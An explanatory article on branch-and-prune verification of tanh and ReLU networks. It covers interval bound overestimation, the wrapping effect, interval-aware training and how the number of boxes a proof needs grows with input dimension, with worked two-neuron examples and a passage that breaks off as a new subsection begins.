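# Scaling limits of branch-and-prune on neural networks: interval overestimation and input dimension

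## What branch-and-prune does with a neural network

Branch-and-prune is a method for proving that an inequality holds at every point of a region. A solver computes bounds on a function over a whole box of inputs. If the bounds show whether the inequality holds throughout the box, the solver discards the box; otherwise it cuts the box in two and tries again on each piece. Engineers use the method on neural networks that control physical systems, where testing even a million sampled states can't prove that the inequality holds at the states in between. In practice, the method is limited because the bounds get looser as the network gets deeper and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

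### The question and its negation

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). The activation functions relevant here are tanh and the sigmoid, both smooth S-shaped curves. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid from 0 to 1.

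In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state the verification problem as checking whether a function F satisfies F(x) > 0 for every input x in a box B. In control problems, F usually combines a network with the equations of the system that the network controls.

Take a network small enough to check by hand, y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], and the claim that y stays below 1. In the form above, F is 1 − y. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

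```
 x1 ------- +1 -------> [ tanh(x1 + x2) ] --- +1 ---+
    \               /                               |
      +1         +1                                 |
         \     /                                    |
            X                                       +---> y
         /     \                                    |
      /           \                                 |
    /               \                               |
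 x2 ------- -1 -------> [ tanh(x1 - x2) ] --- +1 ---+
```

The claim is true with a margin of 0.076, because the largest output is 2·tanh(0.5), about 0.924, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0. A little calculus and the symmetry of the formula are enough to find this maximum, but such shortcuts are rarely available for a trained network with hundreds of neurons.

A solver starts from the opposite of the claim, "some input in the box gives y ≥ 1", and looks for such an input. If a complete search finds none, the claim holds everywhere in the box. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes this scheme for a family of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution. In the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, specification files also describe counterexamples, and a property counts as proven when nothing fits the description (Kaulen, Ladner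 and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The negated form suits a search because the solver can stop at the first genuine counterexample and discard any region where it has ruled counterexamples out.

### Intervals and contractors

An interval [a, b] is the set of numbers from a to b, and a box is a product of intervals, one for each input. Arithmetic on intervals uses only their endpoints. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], their difference is [a − d, b − c], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. An increasing function such as tanh needs to be evaluated only at the two endpoints.

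Interval evaluation, also known as interval bound propagation, computes a network layer by layer on intervals instead of numbers. The resulting interval contains every true output, provided the software rounds lower ends down and upper ends up.

On the two-neuron network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−1, 1]. Each tanh then lies in [−0.762, 0.762], and y in [−1.523, 1.523]. This interval includes values above 1, so it doesn't settle whether the box contains a counterexample. The interval is too wide because the two sums cannot both reach 1 at the same point, since the first needs x2 = 0.5 and the second x2 = −0.5. If the box is cut at x1 = 0, both sums are at most 0.5 in the half where x1 is negative or zero. There y is at most 0.924, so that half contains no counterexample. The other half still has an upper bound of 1.523.

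Evaluation alone can only keep or discard a whole box. A contractor shrinks a box without removing any point that satisfies the constraints. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, give the example x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. When y is between 2 and 4, y² is at least 4 but x is at most 2, so there is no solution in that range and the contractor reduces y's interval to [0, 2].

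The same backward reasoning works on the two-neuron network under the constraint y ≥ 1. Each neuron contributes at most 0.762, so each must contribute at least 0.238 for the sum to reach 1. This requires both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to be at least 0.243. Since x1 is at most 0.5, x2 must lie within ±0.257. On that narrower box each neuron contributes at most 0.639, so a second pass narrows x2 to ±0.122, and a third narrows it to ±0.019. Interval evaluation then gives y an upper bound of 0.953. This contradicts y ≥ 1, so the box is empty, which proves the claim.

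Interval constraint propagation (ICP) applies the interval contractors for all constraints in turn, repeating until the box stops shrinking. In this example, it completes the proof without splitting the box.

The same contractor fails on practically the same function built from six hidden neurons, three near-copies of each original, with output weights of about one third. Each neuron contributes at most 0.254 to the output, so the other five together can contribute up to 1.27. The sixth neuron's contribution could therefore be as low as −0.27 with y still at 1, but the lower end of its interval is already −0.254. The contractor cannot narrow any neuron's interval and returns the box unchanged. Trained networks usually have many neurons sharing the output in this way, and the solver then has to split the box.

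Gao and colleagues set three conditions for a contractor, which they call a pruning operator. The new box must lie inside the old one, it must contain every solution the old one did, and, if it is not empty, interval evaluation of the constraint on it must still allow a solution. They prove that the search keeps its guarantees exactly when all three conditions hold. A proof depends on the second condition, because an operator that always returned the empty box would satisfy the other two and make every claim appear proved, including false ones.

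### The loop, line by line

Put together, the search looks like this, in a lightly reworded version of the algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse:

```
1  put the starting box on the stack
2  while the stack is not empty:
3      take the top box B off the stack
4      apply the contractors to B until it stops shrinking
5      if B is empty, go back to line 2
6      if some side of B is at least ε wide:
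7          cut B across such a side, put both pieces on the stack
8      otherwise stop and return "δ-sat", with B
9  return "unsat"
```

The starting box on line 1 must be bounded. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, point out that interval solvers cannot certify a property over unbounded space, so the user must choose the box's limits before running the proof.

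Lines 3 to 5 do the pruning. Because line 3 takes the most recent box, the solver settles one piece completely before it turns to the sibling. Line 7 does the branching. *Evaluating Branching Heuristics in Interval Constraint Propagation for Satisfiability* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2019) describes the solver's default, which is to cut the widest side in half. The solver can make other cuts, but each piece must keep at least a fixed fraction of the old side, or the loop might never end.

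On line 6, ε is the precision threshold, the width below which the solver stops cutting. It follows from δ, the error the user will accept. In the analysis by Gao and colleagues, ε is small enough that no constraint function changes by as much as δ between two points closer than ε. The output of the two-neuron network changes by at most twice the larger change in its inputs, so a δ of 0.001 requires an ε of about 0.0005. This reasoning assumes that interval evaluation is nearly exact on such a small box, but a loose interval can contain zero even when the function stays well away from it.

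The loop returns either "unsat" or "δ-sat". "Unsat" guarantees that the starting box contains no counterexample, whatever the value of δ. "δ-sat" means only that a slightly weakened version of the constraints has a solution. For the two-neuron network, the weakened constraint is y ≥ 1 − δ. *LLM2Cert* notes that a δ-sat answer is inconclusive about the original formula. The box returned with it may contain a real counterexample or only a near miss, so the obvious next step is to evaluate the network at a point inside the box.

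When the formulas include sine, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance. Gao and colleagues prove that the weaker δ-version on bounded boxes is decidable and, for common functions such as exp and sin, NP-complete. An algorithm that decides it may still take exponential time.

The answer a user can expect depends on how δ compares with the margin. With δ = 0.001, "unsat" is the only correct answer for the two-neuron network, because no input brings y up to 0.999. With δ = 0.1, both answers are correct and the solver may return either, because no input brings y up to 1 but some bring it up to 0.9. A sensible δ is therefore well below the margin one hopes to prove.

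The solver often reaches the time limit without returning either answer. Huang and colleagues ran dReal on 896 benchmark problems from control, geometry and theorem proving, each with more than seven variables. With the default cutting rule and a limit of half an hour per problem, it solved 292.

### Why smooth networks end up in dReal

dReal is an open-source SMT solver that runs this loop on nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, with a default precision of 0.001. People bring tanh and sigmoid networks to it because it accepts those functions directly, whereas many verifiers rely on the straight pieces of ReLU, the function max(0, x). *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), for example, takes dReal as its baseline because its networks use tanh and do not allow a direct comparison with earlier ReLU methods.

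Much of this work concerns Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a system, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. If such a V exists, the system is stable. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trains a tanh network to serve as V and uses dReal to search for a state that violates these conditions, either because V ≤ 0 or because V fails to decrease. The network cannot use ReLU because the rate of change of V depends on V's derivatives, and ReLU has no derivative at zero. The method adds any state dReal returns to the training data for the next round. dReal may return a spurious state because of its tolerance δ, but adding one to the training data does no harm.

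Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds on these conditions than on the network alone. In one small example from Chang and colleagues, V is tanh(a1x1 + a2x2 + b). Its rate of change contains the factor 1 − tanh²(a1x1 + a2x2 + b) twice, each time multiplied by a different part of the system's equations. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies as if they could vary independently.

Branch-and-prune also has trouble near the equilibrium. V and its rate of change are both zero at that point, so the margin shrinks to nothing and every box around it stays undecided. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the origin from the search. Hu and colleagues do the same, but cover the ball with a separate argument based on a linear approximation of the system. This requires a bound on second derivatives, which they estimate from dense samples, so their certificate is weaker than a proof inside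 the ball.

### What a proof costs

The running time of the loop comes down to one product:

total cost = work per box × number of boxes

Most of the work on each box is contraction, and each contraction pass runs forwards and backwards through the whole network. A pass therefore takes more computation on a larger network, and a box that is hard to prune needs many passes. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, dReal's default rule averaged about 9,000 cuts and 1.4 million pruning steps on the problems it solved, or roughly 155 pruning steps per cut. A rule that tries out several cuts before choosing one averaged only 5,300 cuts but 3.07 million pruning steps, or roughly 580 per cut.

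Most improvements to the method trade time per box against the number of boxes. Linear bounds take longer to compute than intervals but are worth using when they settle larger boxes. Graphics processors lower the time per box without changing the number of boxes. Li and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier built on linear bounds, processes tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The number of boxes depends on how small a box must be before its bounds can prove or disprove the claim, and on how many inputs the network has. Looser bounds require smaller boxes, and every extra input multiplies the count. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes with two inputs and 1,024 with ten.

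## Measuring how interval bounds widen from layer to layer

Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of even x − x. When x lies in [0, 1], the true answer is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the two intervals, so it allows the first x to be 1 while the second is 0. *InTAct* (2025), a paper about networks that learn one task after another, uses this example to explain the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent and so computes too wide a range.

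The overestimation factor is the width of the computed interval divided by the width of the true range on the same box, so an exact bound has a factor of 1. For x − x, the factor is infinite because the true range has zero width.

Overestimation is milder in most cases. For the two-neuron network y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−0.5, 0.5], interval evaluation gave an upper bound of 2·tanh(1), or 1.523, against a true maximum of 2·tanh(0.5), or 0.924. y increases with x1, so its maximum is at x1 = 0.5. The two arguments are then nonnegative and add up to 1. Because tanh flattens as its argument grows, the sum is largest when both arguments equal 0.5. The computed and true ranges are both symmetric about zero, so the overestimation factor is 1.523 / 0.924, or 1.65.

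Both inputs occur twice in the formula, but only the repetition of x2 widens the interval. Raising x1 raises both neurons, so both peak at x1 = 0.5, and interval evaluation can treat the two occurrences of x1 as independent without widening the result. Raising x2 raises one neuron and lowers the other, so no value of x2 maximizes both. The interval result is exactly the true range of tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x3), where x3 is a separate input with the same limits as x2. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) gives a similar case, in which the output neuron of a tiny network gets the interval [0, 5], but reaching the upper end would require hidden values of 5 and 6 at once, which no input produces.

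### The rule for linear layers

A box can be described by its centre and a vector r of radii, one for each input. Interval propagation through a linear layer Wx + b gives a box with radius vector |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. This is because output i is the sum of W_ij·x_j over all inputs j, plus a constant. If each x_j can move by r_j from the centre, output i can move by up to the sum of |W_ij|·r_j. It moves that far when every input is at the end of its interval that pushes the output in the same direction. The bias shifts the centre but does not change the radii.

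The next layer multiplies this radius by its own absolute values, and so on. But a chain of linear layers is itself one linear layer, whose matrix is the product of the others. This gives two different radii:

```
interval evaluation:   |W_L| ... |W_2| |W_1| r
exact:                 |W_L ... W_2 W_1| r
```

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove this rule and highlight where each formula takes the absolute value. Each entry of W_2·W_1 is a sum over paths from one input to one output, with one path through each hidden neuron. The exact formula takes the absolute value after summing, so positive and negative paths can cancel, while the interval formula takes the absolute value of each path before summing, which prevents cancellation.

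The two-neuron network with its tanh functions removed shows how interval bounds widen. Its first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its second layer is (1, 1). Their product is (2, 0) because the two paths from x2 cancel, but the product of their absolute values is (2, 2). With input radii of 0.5, the interval output radius is therefore 2, twice the exact radius of 1. Restoring tanh lowers this ratio to 1.65 because tanh flattens the extremes.

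A two-layer linear network has exact interval bounds only if no two paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but a network restricted to them can represent very little. Mao and colleagues also show that, under this condition, the signs in one row and one column of a d by d product matrix without zeros determine all its other signs. For d = 64, only 127 of the 4,096 signs can be chosen freely.

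### The wrapping effect

The same loss has a geometric form. Take the matrix

```
H  =  1/√2 × |  1   1 |
             |  1  -1 |
```

which has the same signs as the first layer of the two-neuron network. It rotates and reflects the plane without stretching it, and applying it twice returns every point to where it started. Let the input box be the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. After one layer its corners lie at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2), so the true set is a square standing on one corner. Interval evaluation can only describe upright boxes, and the smallest one around the tilted square has twice its area:

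```
   +-------/\-------+
   |     /    \     |
   |   /        \   |
   | /            \ |
   |<              >|
   | \            / |
   |   \        /   |
   |     \    /     |
   +-------\/-------+
```

At this point the interval of each coordinate is still exact. The box is too large only because it includes four corner triangles, which contain pairs of values that the layer can produce separately but never together. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the looseness of interval evaluation in deep networks to such combinations. The second layer turns the tilted square back into [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], but interval evaluation turns the corner triangles too, so the new upright box is [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Every two layers, the true set returns to the same square while the box doubles in width, so after 20 layers the box is 1,024 times too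 wide.

This compounding is called the wrapping effect. The name comes from rigorous software for differential equations, which wraps the set of possible states in a box after each time step. Smaller time steps make the overestimation worse because they require more wrappings.

Interval bounds widen more at each step when layers are wider. A scaled Hadamard matrix of size n has perpendicular rows with entries of ±1/√n, and H is the smallest interesting case. The absolute values in each row add up to n × 1/√n, so each layer multiplies the interval radius by exactly √n, which is 8 for n = 64. No other orthogonal matrix, meaning one that preserves lengths, can have a larger multiplier, because √n is the largest possible sum of absolute values in a row of length 1.

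A random orthogonal matrix is nearly as bad. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, show that the absolute values in one of its rows add up to about √(2n/π) on average, which is 6.4 for n = 64. Their main theorem follows by repetition. After k such layers the smallest upright box around the true set still has a radius of about √(2n/π), whatever k is, while the interval box has a radius of about √(2n/π) to the power k. Dividing one by the other gives these overestimation factors:

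| Layers | 2×2 matrix H | Hadamard, n = 64 | Random orthogonal, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,096 | 263 |
| 6 | 8 | 262,144 | about 10,800 |

The values in the Hadamard column are so much larger partly because the true set shrinks back to radius 1 after every second layer, which does not happen with a product of random matrices.

The theorem's wording covers any sequence of orthogonal maps, but its proof needs random ones. The identity map, for example, is orthogonal but does not widen interval bounds. Krukowski and colleagues study orthogonal layers because people often initialise deep networks that way, so the result describes untrained networks better than trained ones.

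### What tanh changes

The output of tanh never leaves [−1, 1], so in a tanh network the intervals cannot grow without limit. They fill up instead. Suppose a network has 64 neurons in every layer, scaled Hadamard weights, no biases and a tanh after each layer. For input boxes centred on zero, interval evaluation gives every neuron the following radius:

| Input radius | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
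|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.564 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.471 | 0.999 |

With an input radius of 0.01, the true outputs after four layers stay within 0.011 of zero, because tanh is almost linear near zero and the second layer of each pair undoes the first. The interval is about a hundred times too wide. Making the input box ten times smaller delays saturation by only about one layer.

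Once every neuron in the last hidden layer has the interval [−1, 1], the output bound is the output bias plus or minus the sum of the absolute output weights, and it no longer depends on the input box. A user can therefore test for this failure in a smooth network by halving the box, running interval evaluation again, and checking whether the bound stays the same. Krukowski and colleagues saw the same failure in image classifiers whose last step turns scores into probabilities. Even for modest changes to the image, interval evaluation allowed probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.

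Tanh can remove most of an interval's relative overestimation or make it much worse, depending on which side the excess lies. Suppose a neuron's true input range is [3, 4]. If interval evaluation gives [3, 8], the computed interval is 5 times as wide as the true one before the tanh but only 1.2 times as wide after it, because tanh is nearly flat beyond 4. If interval evaluation gives [−1, 4], the ratio is again 5 before the tanh but about 410 after it, because the true outputs span only 0.004 while the computed interval runs from −0.76 to almost 1.

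### Measuring the factor on a given network

For a trained network the true range is unknown, but sampling gives an estimate from below:

1. Choose a box. The starting box is one candidate, and a box of the size at which the solver currently gets stuck is another.
2. Run interval evaluation on it and store the interval of every neuron before its activation function, as well as that of the output.
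3. Run the network on several thousand points of the box, corners included. Starting from the most extreme points, use gradient steps to push the output, and a few neurons in each layer, as high and as low as they will go. Store the smallest and largest value seen at every neuron.
4. Divide the computed width by the sampled width at each neuron, and take the median for each layer.
5. Repeat with every side of the box halved.

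The first layer can be used to check the sampling. Its intervals are exact before the activation function, so any factor above 1 there comes from too few samples. On the two-neuron network, the procedure should give 1 for both hidden neurons and 1.65 for the output. In a deeper network, the bounds stop being useful at the layer where the median factor rises sharply.

The sampled range always lies inside the true range and is never a proven bound, however many points are used. The measured factor is therefore at least as large as the true one. With many inputs, the gap between the sampled and true ranges can be wide. In one Hadamard layer with n = 64 and an input radius of 1, each output can reach ±8, but a thousand uniformly random points reach only about ±1.9, because all 64 inputs must be at the correct ends of their ranges at once to reach ±8. Gradient steps close this gap in a linear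 layer, but in a deep network they may stop at a local peak. Krukowski and colleagues use a thousand random points as their inner estimate for image networks, so part of the distance between that estimate and their computed bounds may come from the sampling.

A tighter sound method gives a limit from the other side. If some other method also encloses every true output, the interval width divided by that method's width can't exceed the true factor. Szász and Bánhelyi compared plain interval evaluation with symbolic propagation, which carries formulas through the layers instead of bare intervals, on six publicly available ReLU networks. With input intervals 0.02 wide, the average output widths were:

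| Hidden layers and training | Interval width | Symbolic width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50, regular | 4.70 | 0.62 | 7.6 |
| 3 × 100, regular | 9.62 | 0.56 | 17 |
| 4 × 1024, regular | 1,088.51 | 1.20 | 907 |
| 6 × 500, regular | 35.15 | 0.08 | about 440 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.1) | 96.23 | 0.02 | about 4,800 |
| 6 × 500, adversarial (0.3) | 29.60 | 0.01 | about 3,000 |

The last three ratios are rough because the symbolic widths have only one significant digit. Even so, they show interval evaluation overestimating by factors in the hundreds or thousands on networks of ordinary size. The adversarially trained networks, which learned from deliberately perturbed inputs, have smaller symbolic widths than the regular network of the same shape, so their true outputs vary less. Their interval widths did not shrink to match, and one is nearly three times the regular network's.

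Very small boxes require no sampling, because a smooth network is almost linear near a point. The two formulas for linear layers apply once each tanh is replaced by its slope at that point. Mao and colleagues use this idea for ReLU networks, where the slopes are 0 or 1. On a small image classifier, their estimate differed from the exact value by less than 0.5% for input radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1. Tanh networks curve everywhere, so the estimate may become inaccurate at smaller radii for them.

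At the centre of the two-neuron network, both slopes are 1 and the factor is 2, compared with 1.65 on the full box. Cutting the box therefore shrinks the computed and true widths together without bringing the factor down to 1. The search still makes progress because the excess eventually falls below the margin.

### Whether training can remove the looseness

Mao and colleagues measure propagation tightness, their term for the reciprocal of the overestimation factor. It is 1 when the interval bounds are exact and near 0 when they are too loose to be useful.

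Before training, a network's width and depth determine how tight its interval bounds are. For a two-layer linear network with independent Gaussian weights and d hidden neurons, the tightness, which is the ratio of the expected exact radius to the expected interval radius, is about √(π/2d). With 500 hidden neurons it is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. The exact formula behind this approximation is the reciprocal of the one that Krukowski and colleagues derive for random orthogonal rows. Scaling all the weights up or down doesn't change the tightness, since both radii scale together. ReLU improves it by a factor of about √2, because it switches off half the neurons.

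The losses multiply in deeper networks. With L layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value for the narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). A six-layer linear network of width 64 therefore starts with an overestimation factor of at least 263. Mao and colleagues measured the same pattern in convolutional networks, where tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

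Training can reverse this if the loss includes the interval bounds. Interval training minimises the error at the worst corner of the computed output interval, so the optimiser lowers the loss by shrinking the interval. Mao and colleagues prove for linear networks that a small training step to reduce the part of the loss due to the box's size doesn't reduce the tightness. The proof assumes, among other things, that the tightness is the same for every pair of input and output and that changes in the weights affect the exact matrix less than the interval matrix.

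The effect in practice is large. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2 of its 255 levels. These are four of the methods:

| Training method | Tightness | Overestimation factor | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only (PGD) | 0.001 | about 1,000 | 81.2% | – |
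| Intervals as a weak extra penalty (IBP-R) | 0.033 | 30 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| Intervals on a small part of the box (SABR) | 0.182 | 5.5 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals on the whole box (IBP) | 0.803 | 1.2 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Full interval training nearly removes the overestimation but lowers accuracy by 18 points. It also yields fewer proofs than the gentler methods. The last column counts images on which the network is correct and a verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer. These verifiers use tighter bounds than plain intervals. A user who has such a verifier gains more from a moderately loose network than from one with almost exact intervals. For someone who has only interval bounds, a factor of 30 may still be too much.

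When Mao and colleagues used interval training on networks of 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at 7 layers and then dropped. Widening a 7-layer network, up to 16 times its original width, kept raising that share. All of these networks are ReLU image classifiers. A tanh network in a control problem has far fewer inputs, and the claim to prove often involves the network's derivatives, so the figures above are at best a rough guide to how interval training would perform there.

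### Which functions allow exact intervals

Some of the looseness remains whatever the weights are. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this with three points on a line. The network must give a negative output at −2, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius below 1 around them do not overlap. For every such radius, interval evaluation on the interval around each point must give only outputs of the correct sign. No feed-forward ReLU network of any size or shape meets this requirement.

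A network that met the requirement would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. The proof then uses a lemma that if a network takes the same value at two points, interval evaluation on some interval strictly between them gives a range that includes that value. So the computed range on some interval [a, b] inside (−1, 1) contains 0. But [a, b] lies within an interval centered at 0 with radius below 1, whose computed range must also contain 0, which violates the requirement.

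One example is the smooth network f(x) = tanh(k(1 + x)) + tanh(k(1 − x)) − 1, with k large, which has the same form as the two-neuron network. On the interval [−a, a] each tanh is at least tanh(k(1 − a)), so interval evaluation bounds f below by 2·tanh(k(1 − a)) − 1. This bound is positive only for a below 1 − 0.549/k, which approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it. Interval evaluation can therefore prove f positive up to a radius of 0.945 with k = 10 and 0.9945 with k = 100.

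For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result, which does not need radii all the way up to 1. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each one. Interval evaluation must also give the correct sign within a fixed radius α of every point, where α is between 0 and 1. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this for 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. This rules out 9 or more points at α = 0.5, and 25 or more at α = 0.1. The limit arises because a ReLU neuron, once active, stays active all the way to one side, so every change of direction adds a neuron whose slope keeps contributing to the interval width at all later points. One hidden layer is always enough to classify points on a line if interval evaluation doesn't have to prove that the classification is correct.

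Mirman and colleagues remark that their theorems carry over to any monotone bounded activation function. For tanh, this is true of the three-point argument but not of the one-hidden-layer bound, because tanh neurons flatten on both sides. For the nine alternating points, eight neurons of the form tanh(10(x − c)), with c = 3, 5, …, 17 and output weights of alternating sign, give computed intervals less than 0.001 wide around values of about 1 and −1. A tiny correction to the output weights and bias makes the values at the points exact. Someone who works with smooth networks can therefore ignore the one-hidden-layer bound.

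An earlier theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds match the function's range to within δ. On every box in the region, the interval computed for this network lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ], where [l, u] is the function's true range on that box. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to a large family of activation functions, including tanh and the sigmoid.

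The results are compatible because the approximation theorem fixes the tolerance first and then supplies a network for it, whereas the three-point result requires one network to be right for every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the margin falls below any tolerance fixed in advance. The function f above is consistent with both results because each choice of k fails on some thin strip near ±1, and a larger k makes the strip thinner. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) separate the two notions explicitly in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. They also show that any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, unlike |x|, has a ReLU network with exact intervals on every box.

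If a claim holds with margin m over the whole box, some network close to the original would let interval evaluation prove it in a single pass, without splitting, but that network is hard to construct. The known constructions lay a grid over the input region and may need a separate piece of network for every box that the grid lines can form. With ten cells along each side, there are 3,025 such boxes for two inputs and about 28 billion for six. Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A fast way to rebuild any given network in interval-friendly form would also be a fast way to approximate the range of its outputs, which they show is harder than the NP-complete problems.

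These results are unfavourable for Lyapunov functions. Along any input axis through the equilibrium, such a function drops to zero and rises again, as |x| does. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022) restates its theorem for functions of this kind, which no network can represent with exact intervals everywhere. The condition that the function decreases along trajectories has no margin at the equilibrium, so a fixed tolerance does not help there either. Away from the equilibrium there is a margin, but the condition contains the network's derivatives, and the approximation theorem covers only its outputs.

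## Estimating how many boxes a proof needs

The number of boxes a proof needs depends on how quickly the error of a bound shrinks as the boxes get smaller, how large the margin is, and how many inputs need to be split. A short formula combines these three factors to roughly estimate the number before the solver runs.

### The box-count formula

Suppose the claim is F(x) > 0 and the solver computes a lower bound for F on each box. Let w be the length of the box's longest side. On small boxes, the lower bound is below the true minimum by at most C·w^p, where C and p are the same for every box. The exponent p is called the convergence order of the bound. Halving w halves this maximum error at order 1 and quarters it at order 2. Interval evaluation generally has order 1, while bounds that also use the slope of F can reach order 2.

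If F is at least m throughout the domain, the solver can discard a box as soon as C·w^p is less than m, so a width just below (m/C)^(1/p) is small enough. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, derive the same width for a solver that searches for a minimum, with its tolerance in place of the margin. A domain of width D in each of n inputs holds (D/w)^n boxes of width w, which gives:

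```
number of boxes  ≈  ( D × (C/m)^(1/p) )^n
```

With D = 2, C = 10 and m = 0.1, this is 200^n boxes at order 1 and 20^n at order 2. The times below assume a solver that settles 10,000 boxes per second.

| Inputs | Boxes at order 1 | Time | Boxes at order 2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 4 seconds | 400 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 44 hours | 160,000 | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 64 trillion | 200 years | 64 million | 1.8 hours |

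A solver that always cuts boxes in half can need more boxes. It cannot divide a side into exactly 200 equal pieces, so it has to use 256, which multiplies the count by 4.4 with six inputs. It also processes each larger box before cutting it, which at most doubles the work.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that splitting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. For an image of 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784, or about 10^236, boxes.

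Looser interval bounds increase the number of boxes by increasing C. On a small box, the true range of F is about G·w wide, where G is the sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives. If the overestimation factor is q, the computed range is q times as wide, with half of the excess at each end, so C is about (q − 1)·G/2. When q is large, multiplying it by k multiplies C by about k and the number of boxes by about k^n. A layer that doubles q therefore needs about 4 times as many boxes with two inputs and 64 times as many with six. At order 2, multiplying C by k multiplies the number of boxes by only k^(n/2).

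Halving the margin has the same effect as doubling C. Multiplying F by a constant does not change the estimate, because it changes C and m by the same factor. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, warn about such rescaling for Lyapunov functions, which remain valid when scaled down. If the solver's tolerance stays fixed, the proof for the scaled-down function finishes sooner only because it is less precise.

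### Counting boxes on the two-neuron network

For y = tanh(x1 + x2) + tanh(x1 − x2), only the repetition of x2 loosens the interval, so cutting x2 alone is enough to prove y < 1. If x2 lies in [a, b] and x1 keeps its full range, the upper bound on y is tanh(0.5 + b) + tanh(0.5 − a). Repeated halving gives these results for positive x2:

| Piece of x2 | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 1.224 | cut |
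| [0, 0.25] | 1.097 | cut |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 1.007 | cut |
| [0, 0.125] | 1.017 | cut |
| [0.125, 0.25] | 0.994 | proved |
| [0.25, 0.375] | 0.949 | proved |
| [0.375, 0.5] | 0.886 | proved |
| [0, 0.0625] | 0.972 | proved |
| [0.0625, 0.125] | 0.966 | proved |

Five pieces cover the positive half and, by symmetry, five more cover the negative half, so the proof takes ten pieces.

The formula gives nearly the same number. The error is at most 0.786 times the width of the piece, because 0.786 is the slope of tanh at 0.5 and tanh only gets flatter beyond that. With D = 1, a margin of 0.0758 and one input to cut, the estimate is 0.786/0.0758, or 10.4. The n in the formula is the number of inputs that need cutting, which may be smaller than the total. A solver that always cuts the widest side doesn't benefit from this, because it also cuts x1. If it starts with x1, it ends up with 19 pieces.

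The margin is still 0.076 if the claim is that k copies of the network, each with its own two inputs, have an average output below 1. Combining the ten pieces of every copy gives 10^k boxes, each of which interval evaluation can settle. The solver may need fewer, because a low bound on one copy can offset a high bound on another, but six copies could still require up to a million boxes. Proving the claim for each of the six copies separately takes only 60 pieces in total and implies the claim about the average, so it helps to look for such a decomposition before running the solver on the joint problem.

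For a trained network, the user has to measure the constants:

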